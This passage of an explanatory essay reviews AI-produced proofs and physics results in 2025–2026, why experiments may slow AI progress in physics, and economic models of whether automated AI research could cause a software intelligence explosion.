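From there, AI took only another seven months to solve problems that the best mathematicians had failed to solve, if the unit distance problem counts. It took eleven months if the standard is a Millennium problem, and thirteen if it is the Riemann hypothesis. Most people with a doctorate never get that far. AI took less time to cross the upper part of the human range than the lower part, perhaps because the gap between a competent mathematician and a great one is smaller than it looks to mathematicians, or because progress was speeding up throughout.

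Both durations measure how long companies took to develop a series of models, not how long one machine would need to learn. In the two and a half years after OpenAI had a model with an average adult's abilities, it replaced that model several times and spent much of the time inventing better training methods. A new system could be trained with those methods from the start, so it might learn much faster.

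The history of one model is more relevant to the forecasting question. OpenAI says it began training the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof on 28 August. The model produced the proof eight days later, on 5 September, while still in training. The 722 manuscripts, which Infobae says came from the same model, appeared on the 39th day. Within six weeks, then, one system had solved a Millennium problem and made progress on hundreds of other problems. But it did not start as a novice, since OpenAI had already built Astra and many earlier models, and nobody has published what the new model could do on its first day.

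### Is solving a problem the same as doing mathematics?

All of these results answer questions that can be stated in a sentence or two, and people had posed nearly all the famous questions. Mathematicians also invent theories, which give others new objects to study and new questions to ask. Alberto reports that after the August results, Brown himself said Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures".

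The two biggest proofs fit this description quite well. The Navier–Stokes agents completed a strategy that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had spent years developing, and the Riemann proof began from one of Stepanov's ideas. Without those methods, the agents might have had no starting point for either proof.

Early in 2026 Terence Tao of UCLA compared AI models to jumping robots that can get over a wall no person could climb but cannot plan a route up Everest. AI has since settled the Riemann hypothesis, which was as hard as any open problem in mathematics, so the comparison is out of date about how hard a problem AI can solve. It has held up better on planning, because Alpöge chose the approach.

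Defector's essay argues that good conjectures are scarce and that new ones arise mostly while people struggle with old ones, because that is how they learn which questions are worth asking. A machine that settles hundreds of conjectures in a few weeks could use them up faster than anyone replaces them.

One reply is that the model may already be posing some of the questions itself. Mathematicians told Scientific American that a number of the questions answered in October were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had come up with them. OpenAI did not respond when the magazine asked.

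AI has also found things nobody was looking for. In October 2025 five mathematicians wanted to find the largest value of a certain measure of complexity for shuffles of a deck of cards, and a colleague at DeepMind ran AlphaEvolve on the problem overnight. It wrote about 50 lines of code. When the number of cards was a power of two, such as 16, the code shrank to about five lines, and the mathematicians could see what it was doing. The shuffles it picked out formed enormous cubes in many dimensions, a structure that had gone unnoticed for 50 years. This is some evidence that AI can lead people to new concepts, though people had to recognise the cubes as interesting.

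The line between solving problems and building theories is also less clear than the objection assumes. Évariste Galois developed the beginnings of group theory in the 1830s to solve a stated problem, that of deciding which polynomial equations have a solution formula. Solving a hard enough problem can require inventing something. The unit distance proof used ideas from a distant area of mathematics, and people have since applied the work to other questions, including one about sums and products of real numbers.

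Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, thinks it unwise to rely on the distinction between problem-solving and theory-building. After the Navier–Stokes announcement he told Mint, in *AI is powerful enough to crack our hardest math problems*, that the dream of a human role in mathematics was not completely dead, but that a model capable of the announced result would probably be capable of many other things. In early 2026 Litt expected AI to produce mathematics better than any person's in many measurable ways within 20 years. That leaves plenty of time for AI to learn theory-building later than problem-solving.

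The objection matters less for the forecasting question than for the future of mathematics, because most people who make expert-level contributions never develop a theory of their own. By that standard, AI had reached expert level before the end of 2025 with a person checking its work, and by May 2026 without much help.

It is hard to judge from such a short record whether AI can also build theories. The oldest of the major AI proofs is about six months old, and mathematicians have barely begun to read the newest. Alpöge says that he is not yet an expert in the parts of the Riemann proof that Claude worked out, and that his summary of them, based on a machine-written one, might make no sense. Those millions of lines may contain the start of a new theory or just a very long calculation.

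## Why might physics take longer than mathematics?

Physics might take longer than mathematics because a theory can be free of mathematical errors and still be wrong about nature, so it has to be tested by observation. Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravity, in November 1915, but astronomers did not confirm its prediction of how much the sun bends starlight until a solar eclipse in May 1919. A proof checker can settle a theorem without any observations. The Lean community certified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis one day after Alpöge released it.

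A theory can explain a known measurement or predict a new one, and Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives an example of each from general relativity. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain, and Einstein's equations gave that figure with nothing adjusted to fit. The equations also implied that the Sun bends passing starlight by twice the Newtonian amount, which nobody had yet measured. Successful predictions impress physicists more, because a theorist who already knows a result can shape the theory to match it.

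How much waiting for experiments adds depends on the kind of physics. Some physicists work out what an accepted theory implies, some look for a new theory to explain existing measurements, and others can't make progress without a new experiment.

### Calculating with known theories

AI has made the most progress in calculation. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five AI agents on 50 unpublished problems from working physicists. A typical problem takes a world expert up to a day. One asks for the Page time of a black string, a stretched-out relative of a black hole. The Page time is when the entropy of the escaping radiation stops growing. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions. The agent has to find or remember that paper, adapt the equations to four dimensions, and solve them numerically without making errors at the points where they blow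 up. A co-author of that paper needed about a day, even with the original calculation available.

| Agent | Solved with web search | Solved without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Astra's answers cost less than $3 each on average. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences between scores mean little.

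The scores rose quickly. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results from September. The team later scored Astra at nearly 90%, then found that several of its supposed mistakes were errors in the experts' own answers. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin wrote one of those answers. He now has Astra check one of his old papers every day, and it has comments on almost all of them, according to *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (unwire.hk, 2026). Suvrat Raju, who started the project, does not plan a harder set because the contributors had already submitted the hardest problems they could think of.

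The test graded only final answers, and a faulty argument can still produce the right number. Two other benchmarks from October 2026 are meant to be closer to research. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems in which a model must derive published results and 43 in which it must work out what happens when the physical assumptions change. Models still fail on it in ways that include missing arguments as well as algebra mistakes. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) consists of 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, chosen because someone could check the decisive step of a solution fairly clearly.

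Chandra and colleagues stopped most attempts after eight hours. Even if one copy spent the full eight hours on every problem, it would get through 90 such problems in a month. An expert working eight-hour days would need more than four months to put in the same hours. A thousand copies would get through 90,000 problems, probably far more than physicists have thought worth asking.

Some recent calculations were much harder than a day's work. The first to attract wide attention came in February 2026 and concerned gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists describe a collision by its amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of a particular outcome. They had long treated gluon amplitudes as zero when one gluon spins in the opposite sense to all the others. Four physicists found that these amplitudes are not zero when the gluons' momenta line up in a special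 way. They worked out the formulas by hand for up to six gluons but could not simplify the complicated expressions they got.

According to the 4 gravitons blog post *About the OpenAI Amplitudes Paper, but Not as Much as You'd Like* (2026), people found the complicated formulas, GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them in a special case and guessed a formula for any number of gluons, and an internal OpenAI model then proved it. The proof took 12 hours, and the physicists spent another week checking it by hand and writing the paper (Harvard Gazette, *Can a chatbot be a co-author?*, 2026). The physicists also had two independent checks, described in NDTV's *ChatGPT Spends 12 Hours Reasoning To Derive New Physics Formula*. The formula satisfies a standard rule for building large amplitudes out of smaller ones, and it behaves correctly when one particle's energy shrinks towards zero.

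Andrew Strominger of Harvard, one of the four, said that they might have found a clever trick the next day or might never have found one. 4 gravitons was less impressed, and compared the AI to a keen newcomer who tidies up results that busier people have neglected. On either view the contribution was expert-level, since newcomers publish papers of that kind.

OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) followed on 4 March as a sequel on gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. MarketNews reports that GPT-5.2 Pro and the physicists produced it in less than three days, then spent three weeks verifying it. The work therefore took less than a month, but people spent most of that time checking it.

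Matt von Hippel, a former particle theorist who writes *4 gravitons*, challenged AI companies to take on one of the major unsolved calculations in his old field. One option was to calculate a collision to nine loops. Each loop adds a round of quantum corrections and steeply increases the work. Staff at Anthropic asked Claude which problem it was most likely to manage, gave it a one-sentence prompt and kept telling it to continue. It completed the calculation, and the computing cost one to two thousand dollars. Lance Dixon, a leading specialist, confirmed the answer. The mathematician Peter Woit, a persistent critic of hype in physics, notes in *Some HEP-TH News* that Claude apparently used known methods rather than inventing one.

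### Putting known theories on firmer ground

Some of AI's largest results in physics are mathematical results about physical theories. The Standard Model is the accepted theory of the known particles and every force except gravity. It agrees closely with experiment, but physicists have never had a complete mathematical definition of it. They usually calculate by adding up a series of corrections, which works only when the forces are weak enough.

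One way to define such a theory exactly is to replace continuous space and time with a grid, or lattice. This works well for the strong nuclear force. The weak force is harder because it treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently. On a lattice, the rule that picks out the left-handed particles depends on the surrounding force field, so the set of particle states to sum over changes whenever the field does. Each set comes with an arbitrary phase, a kind of angle. The phases must fit together so that changing the field step by step and returning to the starting point gives back the original phase. In the late 1990s, Martin Lüscher showed how to do this, but only for a simpler class of forces.

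*A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (Craig, 2026) extends the result to a class of theories that includes the Standard Model. The method reconstructs a smooth field from the values on the grid, samples it on finer and finer grids, and compares the left-handed particles on each grid with those on the next. The differences shrink fast enough to add up to a definite phase. Craig calls the outcome a "candidate" definition of the Standard Model.

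Nathaniel Craig, a particle theorist spending a year at OpenAI, had apparently never published on lattices before. In a statement Woit reproduces in *AI and Chiral Fermions*, Craig says he proposed the strategy, revised it over several rounds with GPT-6 Astra and outside experts, and ended up with a proof led by Astra. Woit found the collaboration very interesting and called the result a "modest advance". He thinks it is still far from a full definition and won't allow new calculations of the weak force in practice. He also suspects that researchers had abandoned this line of work for good reason, though he had not followed the details of the proof.

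OpenAI's models also proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong force without quarks. "Existence" means that the equations define a consistent quantum theory. The related Millennium Prize problem also requires proving that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, which the models did not do. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, says the models produced the proof on 9 September and the company finished translating it into Lean on 16 October. The translation took over five weeks, compared with 17 hours for Navier–Stokes.

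The company also described part of this work as a "unified completion of the Standard Model". Woit objects in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that the 1,147-page manuscript has no Higgs field, which the Standard Model needs to give particles their masses. The pure Yang–Mills proof matters mainly to mathematicians, since, according to 4 gravitons, any physicist would be happy with the theory Yang and Mills wrote down in 1954.

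### New theories for existing data

Chandra and colleagues noticed that although agents calculate very well, they had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Their explanation is that a calculation with a definite answer comes late in research. Someone first has to construct a theory, find a good question to ask about it, and turn that question into something calculable. When the original problem proves too hard, a good physicist switches to an easier one that is still interesting, and the agents were poor at this. When asked for new problems, the agents focused on details that people found dull. The researchers say these are impressions rather than measurements.

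Quantum gravity needs all of those skills. General relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time, and quantum mechanics governs everything else. When physicists combine them in the usual way, the quantum corrections become infinite. In September 2025 Sam Altman asked the physicist David Deutsch whether a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain how it did it would count as AGI. Deutsch thought it would, according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

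Fourteen months later, in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, the physicist Chandrasekaran (2026) proposed a solution he had developed with an AI. He considers a diamond-shaped region of spacetime, bounded by the light that leaves one event and the light that arrives at a later one. Most calculations assume a fixed spacetime and study small ripples in it. Chandrasekaran instead first solves the classical equations that restrict what can happen on the diamond's boundary, then applies quantum rules to the quantities that remain free. He joins neighbouring diamonds by summing over the states on their shared boundary.

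The method gives a finite value for the creation and annihilation of a pair of gravitons, where the usual expansion gives infinity. It also reproduces the standard formula for black hole entropy and, at large scales, Einstein's equations.

*GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory* (Faisal, 2026) notes that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford, is also on OpenAI's reasoning team. His 83-page paper credits Astra with helping to develop several of its calculations and proofs, over "many months" and about 400 million tokens. That is not many tokens by 2026 standards, since the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 325 times as many in 88 hours. A single copy writing 750 tokens a second could produce 400 million in about six days, and Astra presumably read some of those tokens rather than writing them. Most of those months must therefore have been spent on something other than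 generating text.

Chandrasekaran's account of how he works suggests what that was. Speaking about another project at an OpenAI event in October, he said that the scientist chooses the question, sets the physical assumptions and judges which answers matter, while the agents calculate, try alternatives and recheck the arguments. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) quotes him as saying that only human judgement can tell whether a result is legitimate or relevant.

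Physicists disagreed with the paper within days. Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026) that the paper "doesn't even come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity". He objects partly to its starting point. To turn a classical theory into a quantum one, physicists replace ordinary quantities with operators, whose order of multiplication matters. Different orders give different theories, and none is guaranteed to lead back to general relativity. He finds that the paper sidesteps some old problems and assumes others away. For example, according to a critique summarised in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), the paper takes it as an axiom that the physics does not depend on the choice of coordinates, without showing that a consistent theory can satisfy all the axioms.

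Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* mentions that Oppenheim has a rival theory, but it also lists limits stated in the paper itself. The paper covers only space without matter and offers nothing that anyone can measure at present, and one step rests on a plausible argument rather than a proof. Nobody has checked the paper in Lean, which could confirm only that the conclusions follow from the assumptions.

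Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* collects other reactions. Woit called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt. The astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complained that it contains no testable hypothesis. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri was kinder, thinking that so much material would have taken years to produce before AI and that an ordinary paper like this would have attracted less excitement and anger.

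Kajuri describes a similar case in *AI's First Physics Paper*, about an earlier paper built on an AI's idea about quantum mechanics. He would have been quite impressed if a graduate student had thought of the idea, but the AI had missed relevant literature and Oppenheim had found problems with the argument.

A month is probably long enough for an AI to write down a new theory. Einstein had his first idea about gravity and acceleration in 1907 and took eight years to reach the finished equations. He also did a lot of other physics in those years, so at 2,000 hours a year the theory took him at most 16,000 hours. A machine as able as Einstein that ran at 50 times human speed without rest would do that much work in about 13 days. Getting other physicists to agree that the theory is right would take longer, as Chandrasekaran's paper shows. If several theories fit all the existing data, nobody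 could choose between them within the month.

### Could a machine have found relativity?

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a known answer. Developers would train a model only on what people knew in 1911 and then see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915.

A library from 1911 would contain most of the ingredients of general relativity. Einstein had published special relativity in 1905, and Hermann Minkowski had recast it as the geometry of spacetime by 1908. Mathematicians had already developed the geometry of curved spaces that Einstein later used, and astronomers had recorded the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Einstein had also predicted that gravity bends starlight, though his 1911 figure was half the correct one. So a model that passed would have combined existing ideas and observations in a way that only a handful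 of people were attempting, rather than deducing gravity from nothing.

The main danger is that later knowledge leaks in. A scanned book from 1890 may have a modern introduction, and a library catalogue may give the wrong date. Developers usually teach a model to answer questions by training it further on example conversations, which people living today would write. The questions themselves can hint at the answer, since nobody in 1911 would have asked whether gravity might be the curvature of spacetime unless they already half suspected it. Knowledge can also leak in more subtly through selection. If the model makes 10,000 suggestions and a physicist picks out the one that resembles general relativity, the physicist has supplied the hardest part. A fair test would make the model choose its own best theory and calculate the bending of starlight from it before anyone gave it feedback.

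Today's models cannot take the test by pretending to live in 1911. Astra and Opus each solved 46 of the TheoPhysEval problems without web search, including some that rely on formulas from particular papers, which suggests that they had memorised much of the literature. The same worry applies to reproductions of newer work. Alex Lupsasca, an OpenAI physicist who worked on the gluon result, says in Latent Space's *Doing Vibe Physics* that GPT-5 reproduced one of his best papers in 30 minutes. This was startling, but it is weaker evidence than a new result would be, because the model may have seen closely related work.

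A failure would also be hard to interpret. Far less text survives from before 1912 than leading models now train on, so a model trained only on that text might fail simply because it had too little data.

The one TheoPhysEval problem that no agent solved is a little like Hassabis's test. The task was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, whereas most of the other problems involve deriving the consequences of a given theory. Agents may therefore be weak at inferring laws from data, but this was only one problem, and its solution relied on a somewhat stretched reading of the question.

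Hassabis's test asks an AI to come up with general relativity. Examiners can mark the answer because the theory is already known, but for the same reason they may give it away. Altman's test asks for a theory of quantum gravity. Nobody knows the correct theory, so examiners can't leak it, but they also can't tell whether the AI's answer is right.

### How little data would be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *That Alien Message* (2008) that a sufficiently fast and intelligent mind would need very little data. He imagines a world of exceptionally clever people who receive pictures from another universe, one frame at a time, and have years to think about each. After a few frames, they have worked out much of the senders' physics, though hardly any time has passed for the senders. In this analogy, the clever people represent a superintelligence and the senders represent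 us. Yudkowsky suggests that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

One view is that people need so many experiments because they waste nearly all the information they get. One bit of perfectly chosen evidence halves the number of possibilities, so 30 bits are enough to pick one hypothesis out of a billion. A frame from an old webcam, with 640 by 480 pixels at 24 bits each, contains over seven million bits.

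The history of Mercury's orbit gives Yudkowsky some support. Astronomers had found the discrepancy in the orbit by 1859, so they had evidence for general relativity more than half a century before the theory existed. Physicists today also have many unexplained observations, such as those they attribute to dark matter, and an AI could check a new idea against them within hours.

But most of the bits in a picture do not help to choose between the theories that matter. In probability theory, evidence changes the odds between theories A and B by this rule:

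new odds = old odds × (probability of the data if A is true ÷ probability of the data if B is true).

If both theories predict the same picture, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change, however fast the observer thinks. For an apple that falls one metre on Earth, Newton's and Einstein's theories differ by less than a billionth of a metre. No webcam could show that difference, no matter how many frames it recorded.

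Even with better data, more than one theory can fit. In 1898 a German schoolteacher, Paul Gerber, published a formula that gives the same figure for Mercury's orbit as general relativity, but physicists later rejected the theory behind it. A superintelligence might also reject it for its poor reasoning, and could prefer the simplest theory when several fit. This would often work, but the theory that looks simplest beforehand is not always right, and only further measurement can show when it is wrong. Yudkowsky's claim about the apple is more modest than it sounds, because he says only that the machine would have thought of relativity. Data is much more important for knowing that a theory is true than for thinking of it.

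Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives this reply a mathematical form. Suppose a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, of which a share r are worth testing. With probability β the researcher picks the best one, and otherwise picks at random. The chance that a given test succeeds is then

β + (1 − β) × r.

Suppose β is 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary researcher. If half of the hypotheses are good, the superintelligence's chance is 95% and the researcher's is 55%, so the superintelligence is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is good, the chances are 90.1% and 10.9%, and the superintelligence is 8.3 times as fast. It can never be more than nine times as fast, because nine is the ratio of the two values of β.

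A large advantage therefore requires many doubtful hypotheses, which someone then has to test. If one in a hundred is good and each test takes a year, the ordinary researcher needs about nine years on average to find a good one. The superintelligence needs about 13 months, which is much faster but still a year past the end of the first month.

The model assumes that everyone's tests take equally long, and it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone, the kind Yudkowsky has in mind. A cleverer physicist might well think of a quicker test or find the deciding measurement in archived data. So the model's result applies only when the evidence does not exist yet and nobody can speed up the experiment that would produce it.

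### Waiting for experiments

In particle physics and astronomy, that experiment can take decades. Dubach points out in *The Physics Department That Slowed Down* that 48 years passed between the prediction of the Higgs boson and its detection, and 99 years between the prediction of gravitational waves and their detection. For most of that time, nobody could build a suitable instrument, and building one was also slow.

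| Work | Time it took |
|---|---|
| Large Hadron Collider, from approval in 1994 to first beam in 2008 | almost 14 years |
| The collider's second run, from 2015 to 2018 | 3½ years |
| LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, from the start of construction in 1994 to the first detection in 2015 | 21 years |
| A battery prototype based on a material that AI helped to choose | 9 months |
| 41 predicted materials, made by a robotic laboratory | 17 days |

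One more month of data adds little to a large experiment. The random error in a measurement usually shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as much data halves it. Extending the collider's 42-month second run by a month at the same rate would have reduced the error by about 1%. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, generally expects AI to speed up science enormously, but he wrote that particle physicists are "limited by data from particle accelerators" and might not do drastically better if they were superintelligent.

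AI can shorten the thinking that surrounds an experiment. Microsoft and a US national laboratory screened 32.6 million materials for the battery in about 80 hours, so the computer search took only a small part of the nine months. Mario Krenn, a physicist at the Max Planck Society, uses algorithms to design experiments, including gravitational-wave detectors that outperform human designs. He says one algorithm took a few hours to find a solution that he and his colleagues had failed to find in many weeks. People then have to order the parts, assemble them and troubleshoot the experiment.

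A month would suit experiments whose equipment is already set up. An AI that planned each day's measurements overnight could run 30 rounds, and more if a robot did the physical work. It could also search the archives of old experiments for effects nobody had thought to look for. In areas of physics that rely on small, quick experiments, the first month might therefore produce many new results, which other laboratories would then want to repeat.

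Quantum gravity is at the other extreme. Its effects should become strong at energies about a million billion times higher than those of the Large Hadron Collider. Kevin Goldstein, a theorist at the University of the Witwatersrand, says in Head Topics' *Leading Physicists Reject OpenAI's Yang-Mills Claim* that the best mathematicians and theoretical physicists will probably be AIs within five years. He still considers a unified theory of quantum gravity highly unlikely in the near future, mainly because experiments cannot easily reach those energies. His colleague Vishnu Jejjala adds that physicists have yet to agree on which principles to start from in quantum gravity, whereas the Yang–Mills proof had a fixed target and a computer that could check every line.

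## Would a human-level AI speed up AI research?

An AI that had to wait years for a new particle accelerator could work on AI in the meantime, because AI experiments run on computers and many finish within hours. If it succeeded, its successor would be better at both physics and the next round of AI research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes I. J. Good's 1965 argument, which depends on this loop. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine "could design even better machines", and Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

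The loop could start with a less capable machine than Good's. An AI that matched the best experts in every field would match the best AI researchers too, and a company could run thousands of copies of it. An AI that matched only an average adult would have to learn AI research first.

The main objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. For example, researchers found years ago that models learn better when their training text contains no duplicate web pages, and nobody can make that discovery again. If an improved AI works twice as fast but the next improvement takes ten times as much work, that improvement will take five times as long. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes full automation from self-sustaining acceleration because a laboratory with no human researchers could still progress more slowly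 each year.

### The growth equation

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones (not the Jones who studied the ages of inventors) put both forces into one equation. In the notation of recent work on AI, it is

Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1 − β).

- A is the level of AI software, for example how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power.
- Ȧ, or A with a dot, is how fast A is rising.
- R is research effort, such as the number of researchers at work.
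- δ sets the overall pace, meaning how much progress a given effort produces.
- λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before, so if β is 1, each takes twice as long.

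In most industries a better product does not supply more researchers. A new variety of wheat does not breed the next one, and Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep up steady growth. Once AI does its own research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. R then rises in proportion to A, and putting A in place of R gives

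Ȧ ∝ A^(1 + λ − β).

Progress accelerates if this exponent is greater than 1, which happens when λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually work with the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, which is the number of times AI software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and better software alone is enough to keep AI progress accelerating. This self-sustaining acceleration is called a software intelligence explosion.

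Suppose that AI has just taken over all of a company's research, that the first doubling of efficiency takes 30 days, and that the AI researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Returns to research (r) | Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Length of the first five doublings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 30, 60, 120, 240 and 480 days | 930 days |
| 1 | 2 times | 30 days each | 150 days |
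| 1.5 | 1.6 times | 30, 24, 19, 15 and 12 days | 100 days |

The workforce doubles each time in all three rows. When r is 0.5, twice as many researchers face four times as much work, so they take twice as long. When r is 1.5, they face 1.6 times as much work, so they take about 80% as long.

If the pattern in the last row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into 145 days. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. Something would end the acceleration first, such as a physical limit or the generation time (how long one round of self-improvement takes).

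### What is r for AI software?

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, apply this reasoning to AI that has fully automated its own research. They estimate that the computers used to train a leading model in early 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and that the number would reach the millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be slow. If each needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, though their efficiency would keep improving.

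To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For example, the efficiency of a typical algorithm for large problems rose by 28% a year over several decades, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates rose by about 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4, an estimate they advise treating with great caution. The research group Epoch AI made more careful estimates for particular fields.

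| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning within limits | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning by trial and error, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson give most weight to the estimate of r from image recognition, because image recognition uses the same kind of neural network as today's leading models. The estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate does not establish that r is above 1.

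Eth and Davidson then adjust their estimate of r. Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompts and tools, might double it. New abilities, which measures of efficiency largely miss, might double it again, bringing the estimate to between 1 and 4. But all the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year, which let them run more experiments and find easy improvements at each new scale. To account for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of an explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and people do not prevent it.

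These adjustments are as large as most of the differences between fields, and they are based mostly on judgement. Later estimates have not narrowed the range much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimate of 1.89 for language models, with a range from 1.07 to 3.21. It also lists an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, from *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's paper.

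Whatever its initial value, r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a limit to how good the software on a given set of chips can get. Eth and Davidson think this limit may be far away. By their estimate, a human brain performs about 10^24 operations by age 30, and the leading models of early 2025 took nearly a hundred times as many to train. If a brain can learn so much with so little computing, better software could presumably come closer to matching it.

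Progress would continue for some time even if r were below 1. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took one month, software would improve about thirtyfold within the first year.

### Can many weak researchers replace a strong one?

Ord points out that when A stands for efficiency, the growth equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence, because it treats every improvement as extra copies of the same worker. Tadepalli objects that, by this logic, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

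His own model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. If AI became a thousand times more efficient at writing code but only people could decide which experiments to run, research would soon go no faster than those people could decide. If AI could do both jobs but never became more efficient, the company's chips would run the same number of AI researchers year after year, and each discovery would take longer than the last because ideas get harder to find.

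An explosion therefore requires both kinds of returns to be above 1, and the lower one determines the long-run pace. Efficiency returns are simpler to estimate. AI efficiency has grown at a rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold, and research staff at 0.86, or a little under 2.4-fold, so the ratio of the two rates is 1.07.

To estimate gains in capability, Tadepalli uses measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The longest time horizon of any model has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the mix of short and long tasks in METR's tests, Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do. If people still did 10% of the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 4% and a second would reduce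 it to 1.6%. He attributes 46% of this progress to software and the rest to bigger training runs, which would not be possible in an explosion on fixed hardware.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

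Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49% of them produced an explosion. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the published evidence, which is poor. The more reliable result is that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower returns in 80% of the simulations. Efficiency growth is also harder to estimate, and the four estimates he combines range from 9% a year to more than threefold a year.

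The model includes the computing power that runs AI researchers, but not the large amounts a company needs to train new models and run the researchers' experiments. Including these would make an explosion less likely. In the model, people also always keep some share of the tasks, however advanced the AI becomes, and an AI with better research judgement than any person counts only as a more efficient one. Removing either of these simplifications would make an explosion more likely.

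### If experiments need scarce chips

Suppose a company's chips can run 100 experiments a day and one in 50 leads to an improvement, so the company makes two improvements a day. If it replaces a thousand human researchers with a million AI researchers, it will have far more ideas but still only enough chips for 100 experiments a day. The AI researchers can speed up progress only by choosing better experiments or making each one use less computing time. If having a thousand times as many researchers raises the success rate to one in ten, progress will be five times as fast.

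In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how well one input, such as thinking, can replace another, such as experiments. If it is above 1, enough researchers can make up for a shortage of chips to run experiments on. If it is below 1, the shortage eventually holds back progress no matter how many researchers there are. At 0, research needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, as a bus company needs drivers and buses.

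Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Based on the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers could replace chips quite easily.

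But the companies' models were also growing, and tests on larger models take more computing power. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many experiments close to the size of the leading models each company had the computing power to run, the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion is possible under the first estimate, but under the second it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

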